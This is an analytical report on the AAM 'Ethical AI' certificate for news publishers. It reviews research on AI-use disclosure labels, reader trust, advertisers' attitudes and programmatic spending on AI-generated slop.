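| Entirely by a human | 62% |

The share of readers comfortable with AI use in news rises by nine percentage points when a person oversees the AI, and by another 22 when a person does most of the work. Readers seem to care more about how much of the work AI does than about whether someone oversees it. AAM's certificate requires human oversight but doesn't limit how much news AI can write.

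Only 33% of respondents thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, and in Britain only 25% did. If certified publishers do check it, a seal could in principle correct this impression. But the people who most need reassurance may be the hardest to reach, because someone who distrusts newspapers may not trust an auditor that newspapers help to fund. Among those who strongly trust the news, 57% believed journalists regularly check AI output, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrust it.

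The most encouraging result for AAM is that 43% expected large differences in how responsibly news outlets would use AI, while 28% expected small ones. Many readers are therefore open to trusting some publishers more than others, which is the distinction a certificate is meant to show.

The institute published its next survey, the *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, in autumn 2026 and extended it to nine countries. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% a year earlier, but only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Greater use of AI has apparently not made people much keener on AI-made journalism.

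Most people also haven't recently seen the labels they say they want. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 24% had seen an AI label in the past week, so people's predictions about how labels would affect them may be unreliable.

### What happens after a disclosure

Trusting News had newsrooms add AI disclosures to real stories, each ending with an invitation to take a survey. According to Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)*, 42% of those who responded said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said more likely. In a 2024 survey by the same organisation, 94% of news consumers had said they wanted journalists to disclose AI use, as WVXU's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026) notes. (This is a different 94% from AAM's figure for advertisers.)

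The result is awkward for AAM, which cites Trusting News among the sources for its claim that disclosure increases trust. But the evidence is fairly weak, because it comes only from people who noticed the disclosure and accepted the invitation to respond. Readers annoyed by AI may have been especially keen to do so. There was also no comparison group that read the same stories without a disclosure.

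Experiments avoid these problems by showing similar people different versions of the same material. In *Or They Could Just Not Use It?*, one of the first such experiments on news, Toff and Simon (2024) showed American readers real AI-generated articles and told some of them that AI had written the articles. Those readers trusted the articles less but did not rate them as less accurate or less fair. Listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust. AAM does not require such a list, but a publisher could easily add one below its label.

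Altay and Gilardi found a similar effect with headlines. Readers thought headlines labeled "AI-generated" were less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The researchers attributed this to readers assuming that AI had done everything without supervision. AAM recommends this wording. It suits an unedited AI-written football report, but readers could easily misunderstand it under a picture that a designer had spent an hour adjusting.

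In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, according to a summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026). The experiments covered professors, managers, designers and investment funds, among others, so the effect is unlikely to be limited to news. Newspapers could still lose quite a different amount of trust, since readers already have opinions about the newspapers they know.

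### A closer look at one-line and detailed labels

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 2026) tested whether a longer explanation helps. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and gave each three sets of four articles, all made with ChatGPT from real news reports. The first set had no disclosure. For the other two sets, one group saw a single line at the top of each article, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph that described AI's role, said a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

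| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Average trust in an article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Average number of source checks per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The one-line label did little harm, but the detailed one seems to have put off subscribers. The effect on trust was smaller and was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles, where the average score fell from 9.9 without a disclosure to 9.2 with the detailed one. Scores for political articles hardly changed, which is odd because earlier studies had found political news more sensitive to disclosure, according to *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026).

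These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The analysis covered only 34 people, most of them aged 25 to 34. The overall fall in subscriptions from 50% to 28% narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall was significant when AI had written most of the article, but the 22% who would still subscribe were only about four of 18 people. The session without disclosures always came first, so some readers may have become tired or bored by the later ones. This order cannot explain the whole difference between the two kinds of label, since it applied to both groups, but with so few people the difference could be partly due to chance.

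Participants could use a token to see an article's source. In interviews, more of them said they had done so because the topic interested them than because of trust, so more source-checking does not necessarily mean less trust.

About two-thirds of the participants preferred the detailed disclosure, even though it seemed to reduce the outlet's subscriptions. Many suggested a short label with a link to more information as a compromise. AAM's rules permit this by letting a publisher link a brief label to its general disclosure. This design is probably the best choice on this evidence, though the researchers did not test it.

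Prajod and her colleagues told all 40 participants to read the disclosure first, but excluded six who said they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. Ordinary readers, who get no such instruction, presumably miss labels more often. AAM recommends but does not require a readable, prominent format, so readers could be even less likely to see a certified publisher's label.

### Why a publisher might still disclose

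These experiments give publishers a reason to hide their use of AI. A newspaper that labels its AI-written articles may look worse than a competitor that publishes the same kind of article without a label. Certification adds to this problem because a certified publisher has promised to use labels.

Schilke and Reimann also found a reason to be honest. People lost more trust when someone else exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. A publisher that thinks only about its reputation would therefore compare two costs. Disclosure is the better choice if

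cost of disclosing < probability of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers trust in a newspaper by 10 points on some scale, and being caught hiding it lowers trust by 25. Hiding it would then lose less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below 40%. The chance is probably much lower for a single short article, but a newspaper that publishes hundreds of AI-written articles without disclosing it gives readers, former employees and rival journalists many opportunities to find out.

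AAM's audit adds little to the chance of detecting undeclared AI use, because it samples only declared AI content. A stronger search for undeclared use would give publishers more reason to label their content honestly.

The drawbacks of labels could also affect which publishers apply. A website full of AI-generated text would have to label nearly all of it, while a newspaper that seldom uses AI could earn the seal with few labels. This would work against the adverse selection that affected TRUSTe's privacy seal, but only if AAM enforced the labelling rules.

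A label that lowers trust can still be useful if readers trust unchecked AI articles too much. The experiments mostly measure whether labels raise or lower trust, but a better test is whether readers trust reliable articles more than unreliable ones. Altay and Gilardi's result is discouraging on this second measure, because the label reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

### Gannett's labelled summaries

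Gannett, the publisher of USA Today, has reported a more positive result. Its vice president of news automation, Jessica Davis, said at a 2025 conference that readers spent 40% more time on articles with AI-generated summaries than on the same articles without them, according to AAM's *Ethical AI in Media* (2025). Each summary has a notice saying how Gannett made it and that a journalist reviewed it, with a link to the company's AI policy.

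This comparison does not isolate the effect of the notice, because one version has both a summary and a notice and the other has neither. Readers may have liked the summary enough to stay despite the notice. To find out, Gannett would also need to show some readers a summary without a notice, though that would mean withholding a disclosure it has promised them.

The extra time might not show greater interest, since readers could have spent most of it reading the summary and its notice. If they usually spent 50 seconds on an article, a 40% increase would be 20 seconds, about how long it takes to read 80 words. AAM's account gives no sample size and does not explain whether Gannett assigned readers to the two versions at random or compared the page before and after adding the summary.

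Gannett's figure is evidence against the fear that labelled AI summaries drive away large numbers of readers, but it is a poor measure of trust, since people also spend time on articles they doubt.

### Whether a seal would work better than a label

The experiments on labels cannot settle how people will respond to AAM's seal, because it describes a company and not a particular article.

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, more so when the stakes were high. In the interviews, the labels eased concerns about privacy and data protection more readily than concerns about how well the AI performed.

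This is the best evidence in AAM's favour, but the people in the survey already knew they were judging an AI system, so the label could only reassure them. Visitors to a news website may not be thinking about AI until they see an "Ethical AI" badge. For some of them, the badge could work like a disclosure of AI use and lower their trust, even in articles that people wrote without AI.

The finding about performance is also relevant, because accuracy is what many readers will worry about most and AAM's audit does not measure it.

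AAM could test its seal quite cheaply with the help of a large publisher. The publisher would randomly show readers one of four versions of an article: with an AI label, with the seal, with both or with neither. It would then ask them whether they trusted the article and what they thought the seal meant. With about 1,600 readers per version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in trust from 50% to 55%. A national news website could recruit that many readers without much trouble. The *Assurance Outlook* cites no experiment of this kind.

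Low general trust in news is a difficult starting point for any seal. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that trust averaged 37% across 48 markets in 2026, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015, and was 25% in the United States. Trust in the most popular individual news brands has held up better, so those brands may need a seal less.

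### What advertisers say they want

AAM's figure for advertisers is harder to assess than its figure for readers. The *Assurance Outlook* says 94% of advertisers want stronger safeguards to ensure that media companies use AI in trustworthy, brand-safe ways. It links to an article by the IAB but gives no sample size, date or question wording, so the figure shows at most that some group of advertisers liked the idea of safeguards. Few advertisers would say they wanted weaker safeguards, and the figure does not show whether those who want stronger ones would pay for them.

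Another IAB survey suggests less concern. For its *State of Data 2025* (2025), the IAB and its partners surveyed more than 500 specialists at agencies, brands and publishers. About half of the brands (51%) were concerned about how agencies and publishers used AI on their behalf, according to MediaPost's *IAB Benchmarks AI Adoption, Evolving Impact On Advertising*. Both figures could be right, because a company can favour safeguards without being very worried.

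Advertisers may also overestimate how much the public likes AI-generated advertisements. Tubefilter's *An AI “perception gap” is separating consumers from brands* (2026) describes an IAB survey of 100 advertising executives and more than 500 younger consumers. In the survey, 82% of the executives thought that these consumers felt positive about AI-generated advertisements, but only 45% of the consumers did. Executives who make this mistake will probably see less need for an independent check on AI.

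### How much advertisers spend on AI slop

Advertisers have a measurable problem with AI slop, the industry's term for low-value content that AI mass-produces to earn advertising money, with little or no human input. Much of it earns money through *programmatic* advertising, in which software buys and sells advertising space automatically, often as a page loads. The advertiser may never see the list of websites in advance.

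In a July 2026 analysis, the anti-fraud group TAG, the Association of National Advertisers and the technology company Fiducia estimated that between 1.3% and 2.4% of programmatic spending on the open web, meaning ordinary websites as opposed to platforms such as Facebook, went to slop (TAG, 2026). The share ranged from 0.11% of one advertiser's spending to 13.84% of another's.

The range comes from two methods. One company classified whole websites, covering about $34 million of spending, and arrived at 2.4%. Another examined individual pages, covering about $15 million, and people checked the pages it flagged. It arrived at 1.3%, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.98% to 1.56%. The lower figure seems more reliable, because a website can contain both slop and decent articles and because people checked the results. AAM's *What Advertisers and Publishers Should Know about the New Study* introduces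 the analysis with the higher figure.

The usual quality checks did not catch slop:

| | AI slop | Other websites |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid traffic | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Advertisements that people could see | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Price per thousand good-quality impressions | $7.08 | $6.15 |

PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time* explains that the standard checks look for bots and hidden advertisements, and that none of them tests whether a person wrote the page. AI slop cost advertisers about 15% more because it did well on these measures. This is a good argument for some kind of check on content.

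It is a weaker argument for AAM's certificate in particular. Known publishers had almost no slop, so an advertiser could avoid most of it by buying only from websites it recognises. Some 88% of slop also appeared on made-for-advertising sites, which exist mainly to show advertisements and which many buyers already try to block. (The numbers do not fit together perfectly. The *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) puts made-for-advertising sites at 1.1% of spending, but 88% of a 2.4% share would be 2.1% on its own. The overlap may count something other than spending.)

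A certificate would be more useful to honest websites that advertisers do not know. Only about one in 27 impressions on unknown websites was slop, so a cautious buyer who blocks every unfamiliar site mostly blocks impressions that are not slop. A certificate might keep a small publisher from being blocked, but slop producers would have the same reason to apply.

Slop and AI-generated content are also different. TAG did not count automatic summaries of data, such as sports scores, as slop, or AI-assisted articles to which an editor had added something original. The Harbour Gazette's football reports would need a label under AAM's rules but would probably not be slop. None of AAM's 13 controls covers originality or usefulness, so a dull, repetitive website could conceivably meet them all if it had good policies, supervised its staff and labelled every page.

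TAG nevertheless recommends independent certification to publishers and names AAM's programme as an example. Scott Cunningham, the consultant who conducted and drafted the analysis, had become AAM's part-time chief product officer ten months earlier. TAG's announcement mentions his consulting company but not his role at AAM. The estimates of slop use data from other companies, and there is no sign that he distorted them. The recommendation deserves more scepticism, and TAG should have disclosed his role at AAM alongside it.

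### Whether certified publishers earn more

AAM presents the certificate as a way for publishers to find new revenue, but the *Assurance Outlook* gives no example of an advertiser that paid more or moved its spending because of the seal. TAG's analysis provides no such evidence either, since it compares slop sites with other websites. It could not have compared certified publishers with uncertified ones, because AAM did not announce its first certified publisher until September 2026.

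Prajod and her colleagues describe research in which people trusted AI-generated news outlets less than outlets with trained journalists, and were less willing to accept advertisements from them. This gives advertisers an indirect reason to care how publishers use AI. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, a reputation for careless AI use could eventually cost a publisher money. A certificate would not necessarily protect the publisher, especially if buyers do not look for it.

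Automated ad buying makes it harder for advertisers to favor certified companies. The software that chooses between thousands of websites does not detect a badge at the bottom of a page, so an advertiser or its agency would have to turn AAM's list of certified companies into a list of approved websites. They have little reason to do this because the list includes only one publisher. Advertisers who buy directly from a magazine's sales staff can take the seal into account more easily.

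To show a financial benefit, AAM would need to compare certified publishers' advertising prices before and after certification with those of similar publishers that did not apply. The comparison group is necessary because prices vary widely over time across the market. In the benchmark's data, the price of a thousand good-quality impressions fell from $12.77 in the last quarter of 2025 to $6.47 in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. A publisher certified during those months could have seen its prices fall by about half for reasons unrelated to the seal.
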